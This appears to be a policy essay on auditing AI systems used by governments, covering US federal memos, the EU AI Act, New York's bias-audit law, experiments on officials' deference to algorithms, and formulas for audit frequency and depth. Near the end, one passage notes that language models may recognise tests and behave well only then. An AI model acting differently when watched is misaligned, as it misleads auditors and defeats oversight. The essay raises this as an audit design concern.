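A US federal agency's use of AI is "high-impact" if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget presumes that certain uses qualify, including screening applicants for federal jobs, deciding on benefits and detecting fraud against government services. An official can rebut the presumption in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the determination.

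A high-impact system must meet minimum practices. The agency must test it before launch. If the agency cannot see the code or the model, OMB lets it test the system through queries. The agency must also write an impact assessment that includes comments from an independent reviewer, someone at the agency who did not help develop the system. The official who signs to accept the risk receives these comments, but OMB's memo does not require the official to act on them. After launch, the agency must monitor the system and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. The chief AI officer can waive any of these practices but must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. OMB does not set a schedule for reassessing systems that follow the practices.

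Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies that its reporters contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others. NASA told the reporters that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, though its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had published no update.

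Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Energy Department did it for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory. These changes may have been correct, since software for managing records or drafting emails rarely determines anyone's rights. But each agency decides whether its own systems are high-impact, and therefore whether it has to do the extra work.

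In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, encouraged agencies to use the lighter category, "not high-impact", more often. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises that AI that screens résumés, ranks candidates or recommends rejecting them is typically not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and uses it to justify the decision. OPM reasons that the decision is then based on the official's judgement rather than the AI output.

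OPM requires more than a signature. If officials approve the outputs without reading the underlying record, or if the recorded reasons for a rejection merely repeat the AI's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The agency should also check accuracy by sampling, especially where the tool might remove someone from consideration. These are good conditions, and an auditor could test most of them. But exempting a use from the high-impact rules also removes the duty to have an independent reviewer, who would be well placed to notice if officials stopped reading the files.

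FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes a similar objection from Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but pointed out that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without an agency classifying it as high-impact. An AI summary of a candidate that includes a recommendation will probably influence whoever reads it. Canada's rule avoids this problem because its government lists résumé screening as within scope even when an officer makes the final choice. The American exemption depends much more than the Canadian rule on whether human review really limits a system's authority, which is a question for experiments.

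### The EU's duties and their delay

The AI Act lists purposes that make a system high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, recruiting staff, or assessing asylum applications. A system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it does not materially influence the decision, for example because it only carries out a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so most tools that score individuals should still count as high-risk.

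Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who will be affected, how the system could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if things go wrong. They send the results to a national regulator. They must update the assessment if circumstances change, but the Act sets no fixed date for reviewing it. They must also monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months. The vendor must run its own monitoring programme and report serious incidents.

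For most listed purposes, the vendor certifies before sale that its own system meets the technical requirements. The regulator can later demand documents and investigate. This process gives auditors useful records but does not guarantee that an outsider will read them.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a resolution of 16 June on the amending regulation, is part of that change. There is therefore no record yet of how well public bodies carry out these assessments under the Act.

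### Impact is different from delegated authority

A system's likely impact doesn't always match its delegated authority. Software that summarises asylum files makes no decisions if an official reads every file, but a misleading summary could still contribute to sending someone back to danger. An agent that books appointments at a benefits office might act without anyone's approval, but its worst mistake would usually cause only a wasted journey.

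If an audit office could examine only one of these tools, it should choose the asylum software, and an impact-based rule would lead to the same choice. The booking agent still needs some checking of a different kind, because nobody reviews its choices one by one. It could give people without internet access the worst appointments for months before anyone noticed. Checking a sample of its logs occasionally might be enough.

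Under Canada's directive, systems are scored mainly on impact, and those at the higher levels have less authority because a person must make the final decision. Under M-25-21, an agency instead starts by assessing how much the decision rests on the AI output. If it does not rest much on that output, the extra safeguards do not apply, however serious the decision is. The EU's exemption for minor tasks is similar but narrower, because systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

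OMB's exemption fits poorly with its own description of risk. That description covers the risks of using AI whether the system informs a decision or makes it, and whether or not the people involved know how much it influenced them. By that account, limited formal authority is weak evidence that a system is safe to exempt from scrutiny. Impact and authority would be better scored separately. High impact would call for a deeper audit, and wide authority for more frequent checks on what the system has done.

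### A value standard written into contracts

The rules above mostly concern procedures and leave agencies to find their reference values in other laws, but M-26-04 supplies the values itself. It implements the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and applies to any language model a federal agency buys, except national security systems. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026.

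The principle of truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

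The standard for truth-seeking is easier to audit than the one for neutrality. An auditor can ask the model some questions with well-established answers and others on which the evidence is mixed, then check whether it answers the first group correctly and expresses uncertainty about the second. Neutrality is harder to audit, partly because people disagree about which positions are neutral and partly because the rule refers to intention, which an auditor cannot determine by querying the model. If a model leans towards one party because of its training data, without anyone having planned it, it is unclear whether its developer has broken the rule.

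For every purchase, OMB requires the agency to ask the vendor for at least its acceptable use policy, guidance on using the product, and a model, system or data card. The card summarizes how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found. The vendor must also give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

An agency may ask the vendor for more information if the planned use calls for it, for example because the public will talk to the model directly. This enhanced level covers the hidden instructions developers give the model, the types of output its filters block, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. It also covers the vendor's bias tests, such as prompt pairs, which compare the model's answers to two requests that differ only in political side, perhaps to defend a tax rise and to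 defend a tax cut. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding highly sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights, where possible.

These principles have more force than most ethical guidelines because they are terms of the contract. Agencies should make them material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Clauses already in contracts would presumably outlast it, but agencies would no longer have to include them in new contracts.

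The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how an agency can make the standard stricter. Its model clause requires contractors to verify every year, or as often as the government specifies, that their systems still comply, and to give advance notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. If a contractor does not fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system.

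The clause also words its neutrality requirement differently. By default, the system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. An auditor can test this without knowing what the developer intended. However, the contractor runs the tests and writes the report, and the department receives the results only if it asks for them. The clause does not cover the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

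### Whether the contract standard is too weak

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) argues that OMB memo M-26-04 lets vendors assess themselves. OMB does not specify how much detail a card must contain, so one company can describe its tests at length while another offers generalities. Hickok cites xAI's card for one version of Grok, which acknowledged political bias without describing any meaningful remedy, and its card for the next version, which did not mention bias. Vendors also choose which benchmark scores to present. Hickok notes that an earlier OMB memo on buying AI called for independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not repeat this for language models.

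Existing contracts are another gap. Agencies need to amend them only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they exercise an option to extend. Most of the leading developers already had federal contracts when OMB issued the memo. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025. Unless an agency amended it or an option came up earlier, that contract could run without the new terms until about March 2027, most of the way through the memo's two-year life.

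Hickok objects that feedback reports usually go to the vendor, which then decides whether anything is wrong. This is mostly right, though agencies may learn of some problems directly because OMB requires them to set up processes for their own staff to report violations. Members of the public have no equivalent channel. Sending the agency a copy of every report would take little effort and would show auditors where to look.

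An auditor can check whether a language model's answers are true without settling how the model arrived at them, so some of the criticism is less persuasive. Hickok, for example, doubts that language models can meet a standard of truth at all, because they reproduce patterns in their training data and have no mechanism for determining facts.

The government's main argument for light rules is that heavy ones keep useful tools out of public service. When OMB issued its April 2025 memos, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* makes the same case for hiring, which takes the federal government 87 days on average. Delay also harms applicants who need the job and citizens waiting for an understaffed office to answer them.

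Strict rules also pose problems specific to language models. Agencies often buy these models through resellers who cannot obtain details of the training process, so a strict disclosure rule might exclude sellers without revealing anything. The appropriate checks depend on how a model is used. OMB notes that truthfulness matters more than political neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. And a strict rule on ideology would be risky under any administration, since officials could call a model biased because they disagreed with its answers.

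These arguments are better reasons to keep paperwork demands modest than to rely on vendors' tests. An agency can run its own prompt pairs or check a few hundred factual answers without access to trade secrets. It could share the results with other agencies that use the same model to keep costs down. The political risk is also a reason to publish the test questions after use, so that outsiders can judge whether they were fair.

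### New York's yearly audits

Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a test of whether auditing at a fixed interval works. Since July 2023, New York City employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates have needed a bias audit from within the past year. The auditor calculates disparate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the published results are bad.

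In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and the required notices to candidates from 13.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some did not use such tools, and others may have concluded that the law did not apply to theirs. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer who decides that its recruiters give the score no more weight than other criteria can skip the audit without telling anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

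Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office later reviewed the city's enforcement in a report of December 2025. The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied on complaints, and when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, three quarters did not reach the right place. Candidates rejected by software often don't know that software was involved, which makes it hard for them to complain.

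Too few audits appeared in New York to show whether yearly checks work better than more or less frequent ones. New York's experience does show that a set interval achieves little when the organisation being audited decides whether it needs an audit and nobody checks that decision. The American federal rules share part of this weakness, though they require agencies to record their reasons and normally to publish a summary. A legislature that wants regular audits should first require a register of every system in use, including those judged exempt, and have someone test a sample of the exemptions.

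### When a central body should do the work

An audit office or central regulator could not examine every government chatbot and scoring tool in depth. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, an article on how American administrative law should adapt to AI, proposes reserving central review for the most consequential systems and leaving the rest to the agencies that run them. Similarly, an office within the US Office of Management and Budget already reviews significant regulations before agencies issue them, but not minor ones.

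The article also proposes that a material change to a model should trigger a new process. This suits AI better than a fixed schedule alone, because a vendor can replace the model behind a service a week after the annual audit. Canada and the EU already require departments to revisit their assessments after certain changes, but a department may not know that the vendor has changed anything. The Energy Department's advance notice requirement would help.

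Central review has the same weakness as the high-impact label if agencies choose which systems to submit. The reviewer should be able to call in any system, and should occasionally pick one at random from those that agencies consider minor. Otherwise, the most questionable systems might escape review because their owners understated what they do.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi, Kriecherbauer and colleagues (2024) drew on nine audit regimes, including those for nuclear safety and the life sciences, to ask when public bodies should do the auditing themselves. They found that the best split between public and private auditors varied by industry. The case for direct public auditing was strongest where failures would be very harmful, where auditors needed sensitive information, and where safety claims were expensive to verify. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take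 part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. They would leave most black-box tests and reviews of a company's management to private auditors under public supervision.

Stein and colleagues studied companies that develop advanced AI, so their conclusions apply only partly to a benefits office. Their point about sensitive information applies well, since a private auditor could also leak details of a fraud model's features. Staffing is the harder problem. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. A national audit office with a handful of specialists would have to choose a few systems each year and rely on agencies' own records for the rest.

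## What experiments with officials show

Canada's directive and the American memo on high-impact AI both treat an official's review as a limit on a system's power. Review limits the system only if officials recognise bad advice and reject it. By the late 1990s, psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. A benefits officer might overlook a false claim because the system didn't flag it, or stop a valid one because the system did, even though the file shows the claimant is entitled.

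### Over-following and selective following

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments, all from the Netherlands, on whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. In the first, 605 participants had to make a decision about a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Those who read that it came from an algorithm did not follow it more often.

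The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence than the earlier participants.

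The finding on automation bias is only that participants deferred to the algorithm no more than to a human expert. They may have deferred too much to both.

Dutch police officers who used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system also followed its advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen report in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) that the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations made no difference. Such officers may well correct a faulty system when their own judgement is good, but they could also override a fair one because it contradicts a prejudice.

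*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission ran in the summer of 2023. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI support. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a generic model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but the group followed it as readily as the second group followed the fair model.

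Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model did not, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women. Yet both models had little influence on individual choices. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. So a system that people often overrule can still change which groups do well. The participants worked in the private sector and had little at stake, so the size of the effect may differ in a ministry.

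Evidence from real courts also suggests that advice carries its own authority. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the risk a judge takes in making a decision. A judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice would presumably get less of the blame if the defendant committed another crime.

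### Green's case against relying on human review

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

Green argues that most research gives little reason to think people can do what these policies require. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Officials who have discretion may use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges made the opposite mistake and often overrode recommendations to release defendants. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with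 the same risk score. None of the policies that required meaningful oversight defined it.

He also thinks the promise of human review makes doubtful tools acceptable and moves blame for their errors from vendors and agencies to junior staff. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county claimed the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use their discretion.

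Green would require an agency, before launching a system, to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of human review works. The agency would then publish the justification and could not use the system until the public had reviewed it and a democratic process had approved it.

Later research supports Green's scepticism about most reviewers but not about all of them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in one American city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and were less likely to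 overreact to striking events.

Algorithms do not always beat judges, either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which giving a judge a risk score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them worse. In Allegheny County, staff overrode many of the tool's errors, as Green acknowledges. In a recruiting study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), human review of an AI system's recommendations raised their score on a measure of gender fairness from at most 0.699 to 0.791.

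How well people review a system seems to depend heavily on who they are and what they are reviewing. This makes Green's general pessimism less convincing, but it adds support to his demand for evidence about each system, because a ministry cannot assume that its own officials resemble the best tenth of judges.

### Language models and caseworkers

Most of these experiments used a score or a short recommendation. A language model gives a written answer, which can sound just as confident when it is wrong. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested such answers on 125 caseworkers between May and July 2025. They worked for nonprofits in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps, so they advised claimants but did not decide claims.

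Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Ninety-four of the caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%.

Caseworkers who saw no suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, scored 27 percentage points higher, and even those with the worst chatbots scored 8 points higher. But wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and about 20% with a wrong one. On those averages, a chatbot that was right only about a third of the time would leave overall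 accuracy unchanged.

On the easy questions, however, caseworkers without help were right at least 75% of the time, and a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by about two-thirds. Even if correct suggestions led everyone to the right answer, a chatbot would have to be right about two-thirds of the time to avoid lowering accuracy on these questions. The figures are rough because there were only four easy questions, but they show how an average improvement can hide new mistakes in routine cases that staff used to handle well.

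The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, and they reported following about 70% of suggestions regardless of quality. Even with a perfect chatbot, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. As a group, they followed too much bad advice and not enough good advice.

The study has limits as evidence about officials. No real claimant depended on the answers, and 37% of participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the sample because real caseworkers are distracted too. Government staff who decide food stamp claims have more training in the rules than the participants and might be better at resisting wrong suggestions.

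*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, found that frontline workers use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules for it. A written rule that staff must verify every answer is therefore weak evidence that they do so.

### Measuring a system's real authority

Auditors should rate a system's authority by the rules for its use and by how often and how well officials override it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, cites a trial in which judges followed 70% of a risk tool's recommendations and overrode the other 30%.

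Suppose two benefit offices use the same fraud model, and each receives 1,000 recommendations to hold a claim for investigation. Officials override 250 of them in the south office and 40 in the north office. The model has the same formal authority in both offices, but in practice it decides many more cases in the north.

That might be harmless if the north office handles simpler claims, on which the model is nearly always right. But its officials may be approving whatever the model recommends. To find out, the auditor asks experienced officials to decide a random sample of the claims again, without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. Scaled up to all 1,000 claims, the results might look like this.

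| | South | North, if the advice is good | North, if scrutiny is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 250 (25%) | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) |
| Recommendations that were wrong | 250 | 50 | 250 |
| Wrong recommendations that officials overrode | 200 (80%) | 35 (70%) | 35 (14%) |
| Overrides that were correct | 200 of 250 (80%) | 35 of 40 (88%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Followed recommendations that were wrong | 50 of 750 (7%) | 15 of 960 (2%) | 215 of 960 (22%) |

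The north office overrides the model equally often in both scenarios, and its overrides are correct at the same rate, so an auditor who examined only the overridden claims could not tell good advice from weak scrutiny. A random sample of 100 claims where officials agreed with the model would contain one or two mistakes if the advice was good, and about 22 if scrutiny was weak. If scrutiny was weak, the auditor should treat the model almost as if it made the decisions itself.

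A high override rate needs the same check, because officials who overrode a quarter of recommendations at random would catch about a quarter of the wrong ones. The south office catches 80%, so its officials are using some judgement. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied would have failed this check.

The auditor should also compare groups of claimants, because of selective adherence. Suppose officials in the south office cleared 80% of wrongly flagged claimants overall, but 90% of those born in the country and only 50% of those born abroad. Their review would then be adding unfairness of its own.

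*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an auditor cannot judge whether an overseer's decision was biased without knowing the correct outcome. A second, blind decision is an imperfect substitute, since the reviewers may share the office's prejudices. In fraud cases, the auditor can check some of the reviewers' decisions against completed investigations.

Override rates also don't measure what officials would have decided without the model. If they would have held the same claims anyway, the model has little influence even when they never override it. An office could measure that influence by withholding the recommendation in a random share of cases, much as Gosciak and colleagues gave some caseworkers no suggestions, and comparing the decisions.

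Auditing officials' overrides may itself improve them, because officials have a reason to read their files if they know an auditor may reopen them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes earlier research in which social accountability, roughly the expectation of having to justify a decision to others, reduced automation bias.

### Whether the prospect of an audit changes conduct

Loi and Spielkamp's practical argument for auditing was that people behave better when somebody checks on them. The most direct evidence for this comes from two older studies of corruption, neither of which involved AI.

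Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment on more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. A project normally had a 4% chance of a government audit, but some villages were told in advance that theirs would definitely be audited. Engineers independently estimated the prices and quantities of everything used in each road, and Olken measured missing spending as the gap between their estimates and what the village said it had spent. Telling villages they would be audited reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, which was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

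Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. Greater participation reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, even though materials made up three-quarters of spending. He suggests that people may have left the monitoring to one another. A labourer notices an unpaid wage, but missing gravel costs each villager only a little. Complaints about a fraud model could miss problems in a similar way. Claimants will object when a payment stops, but none can see from their own case that the model flags older people more often.

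Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited their use of federal funds. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) studied 2,241 of these audits in 1,949 municipalities from 2006 to 2013. It compared previously audited municipalities with those audited for the first time, which was possible because the lottery picked some more than once. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. In the paper's model of how politicians weigh the risks of corruption, most of the reduction came from a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

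The Brazilian effect, a cut of 8%, is much smaller than the Indonesian one, a cut of eight percentage points. If a quarter of a budget went missing, the first would leave 23% of the budget missing and the second 17%. The studies also made different comparisons. Olken compared a certain audit with an unlikely one, while the Brazilian study compared municipalities with and without a past audit. All of those municipalities could be drawn in the next lottery, so the 8% leaves out any deterrent effect that the lottery had on all of them.

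These findings should carry over to public bodies and vendors, because the people in them can also anticipate an audit and fear its consequences. A ministry that expects an audit might test its fraud model for age bias, keep better records and give officials time to read files. A vendor might take more care over what it promises. But the Brazilian result suggests that audits have such effects only if they can lead to consequences people fear. A contractor that could lose payment under the US Energy Department's clause has more reason to prepare than a New York employer, whose bias audit has no pass mark.

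The comparison with corrupt officials is weaker for faults in AI systems that nobody intended. An official who steals from a road budget knows about the theft and can stop, but a ministry may not know that its model wrongly flags older claimants. In that case, the threat of an audit helps only if it leads somebody to check for the error. Audits probably deter neglect, such as skipping a required assessment, better than they deter hidden errors.

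These findings do not apply directly to the models. The prospect of an audit does not affect a fraud model, which gives the same claim the same score the week before the audit and the week after unless somebody changes the model. Language models may respond to signs that they are being tested, but one that behaves well only during the test makes the audit misleading without improving its behaviour in ordinary use. The threat of an audit can improve a model only through the people who build, configure and supervise it. If they are unaware of a fault, the audit itself has to find it.

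## Calculating how often and how deeply to audit

A hidden fault keeps doing harm until somebody finds it, so the amount of harm depends on how soon the next audit takes place and whether it is thorough enough to reveal the fault. NTIA recommends basing the use of audits on the level of risk, the sector, the maturity of the methods and the resources available. This is sensible, but it doesn't give an audit office a number. Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that fails silently, such as a standby generator that nobody runs until the power goes out, and their methods can give a rough answer for AI systems too.

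### Rating a system's authority

The auditor first needs a rough estimate of how much harm a fault could do, which depends on the authority delegated to the system. Five parts of that authority are fairly easy to rate.

| Part | Low | High | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or decision | Officials read the file and correct the system's mistakes | The system acts alone, or officials nearly always follow it | More errors reach people |
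| Severity and reversibility | A wasted journey | A deportation | Each error does more harm |
| People affected | A few hundred a year | A million a year | The same fault causes more errors |
| Discretion | One score, from fixed inputs | An agent that edits records, writes letters and stops payments | More kinds of fault can arise, and they are harder to find |
| Ease of appeal | People know about the decision and get a quick, impartial review | People don't know that a system was involved | Errors last longer |

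It is better to think of the parts as multiplying than as adding up. A system whose mistakes officials always catch does little harm even if it handles a million cases. If the auditor added up points instead, a low rating on one part could make up for a high rating on another.

The auditor should also keep the ratings separate, because grave effects call for deeper audits and wide authority for more frequent ones.

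### The basic interval

Let an audit cost C, and suppose the auditor repeats it every T years. Audits then cost C/T per year. Faults arise at random at a rate of λ per year, and each does harm worth h per year until an audit finds it. Assume for now that every audit finds every fault. A fault is as likely to arise just after an audit as just before the next one, so on average it lasts for half the interval. If faults are rare enough that they seldom overlap, the total yearly cost is

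C/T + λhT/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost, T = √(2C/(λh)), at which the two terms are equal.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit costs £50,000, a fault arises once every five years on average (λ = 0.2), and an undetected fault does £500,000 of harm a year. The best interval between audits is then one year, and the yearly cost is £100,000, half for audits and half from undetected faults. If a fault did £50 million of harm a year instead, the best interval would be 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The best audit frequency rises with the square root of the harm, so a hundredfold rise in harm calls for audits only ten times as often.

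The rule gives a wider spread of intervals than auditors normally use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice across industries as auditing high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Under the rule, an interval three times as long suits a risk one-ninth as large. The risks of government systems differ by far more than that, so an office that audits everything every one to three years is probably checking its most dangerous systems too rarely, its most trivial ones too often, or both.

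The most important number, h, depends on a value judgement. Under the imagined ministry's fraud model, 4.8% of older claimants went through a needless check, compared with 2.8% of younger ones. Across 20,000 older claims a year, that difference means 400 extra needless checks. If the ministry counts only £50 of staff time for each, h is £20,000 and the formula gives an audit interval of five years. If it also counts the delay and distress to the claimant, and values each needless check at £1,250, h is £500,000 and the interval is one year. A ministry should therefore publish the value it used, because a low one can justify almost any schedule.

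Officials' review matters in the same way. In the earlier example of two benefit offices, 20% of wrong recommendations got past officials in the south office and 86% in the north office when scrutiny was weak. That makes the harm about four times as great in the north, which would need audits about twice as often.

The time it takes to repair a fault does not change the best interval between audits, because it adds the same harm however often the auditor comes. In the example, though, taking six months to fix each fault would add £50,000 of harm a year, as much as the faults cause before they are detected. A ministry in that position might gain more from faster repairs than from more audits.

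Predictable dates are another weakness, because a ministry that knows when the auditor is coming can prepare. Fully random dates would solve this, but with the same number of audits they double the average wait for the next one, from six months to twelve. Choosing a random date within each calendar year raises the average wait only to seven months, which seems a reasonable trade-off for making audits less predictable.

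### Frequent shallow audits or rare deep ones

Real audits miss things. Let s be the chance that an audit finds a fault that exists, which is a simple measure of audit depth. The first audit comes T/2 years after the fault arises, on average. If each audit has the same independent chance of success, it takes 1/s audits on average to find the fault, so there are 1/s − 1 further intervals to wait. The mean delay is

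T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2).

With s = 0.5, a fault lasts one and a half intervals instead of half an interval. The best interval for the first system falls from a year to about seven months, and the yearly cost rises from £100,000 to about £173,000 because the ministry pays for more audits and also suffers more harm.

A shallow audit is worthwhile only if it is much cheaper than a thorough one. The yearly cost at the best interval depends on C × (1/s − 1/2), where C is the cost of one audit and s is the share of faults it finds, so the auditor can use that product to compare two kinds of audit. An audit that finds half of all faults has to cost less than a third as much as one that finds them all, and an audit that finds a quarter has to cost less than a seventh as much.

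Suppose a shallow audit costs £10,000 and finds half of all faults. It passes that test, and the formula gives an interval of about three months between audits, at a total cost of roughly £77,000 a year. But the calculation assumes that the next audit is just as likely to find a fault the last one missed, which is often untrue. For example, repeating queries to the fraud model will never show whether investigators read the files.

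If a shallow audit cannot detect half of all faults, those faults last until the next deep audit. The best plan is then to mix the two, though this may save only a little money. A deep audit every 15 months, with a shallow one halfway between, would cost about £95,000 a year, compared with £100,000 for a yearly deep audit. The stronger reason for mixing them is practical. Gomez and colleagues note that a formal audit can take several weeks and a lot of staff time, so an office could not do a deep one every five weeks, as the £50 million system seems to require. It could run a cheap test that often and do a deep audit once or twice a year.

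*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether companies have removed data from their trained models. The auditor's optimal effort is zero when violations are almost undetectable, rises as detection gets easier, and falls again once violations are so easy to spot that a light inspection is enough. For a ministry whose vendor reveals nothing, this suggests spending the next audit's budget on getting better access.

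Operations researchers have worked out more exact schedules. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* calculates them for inspections that take time and can miss faults, whatever the pattern of failure. But the auditor has to know that pattern, and nobody knows it for a new government system. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* makes a similar point about exact intervals and looks for simple approximations instead. A rough formula seems good enough because the inputs are also rough.

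### How many cases an auditor needs

The depth of an audit depends partly on the number of cases the auditor examines. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 2% of cases for one group and 4% for another. The auditor needs about 1,140 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Detecting a difference between 2% and 3% requires about 3,800 cases from each group.

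The auditor has to know the right answer in each of these cases. If an experienced official needs half an hour to decide each case afresh, 2,280 cases will take about two-thirds of a working year. Halving the sample reduces the chance of detecting the difference from 80% to about 51%. By the product rule above, one full-sized audit and two half-sized ones would be about equally good if cost depended only on the number of cases. But every audit also has fixed costs, such as negotiating access and writing the report, which usually make fewer, larger audits the better choice.

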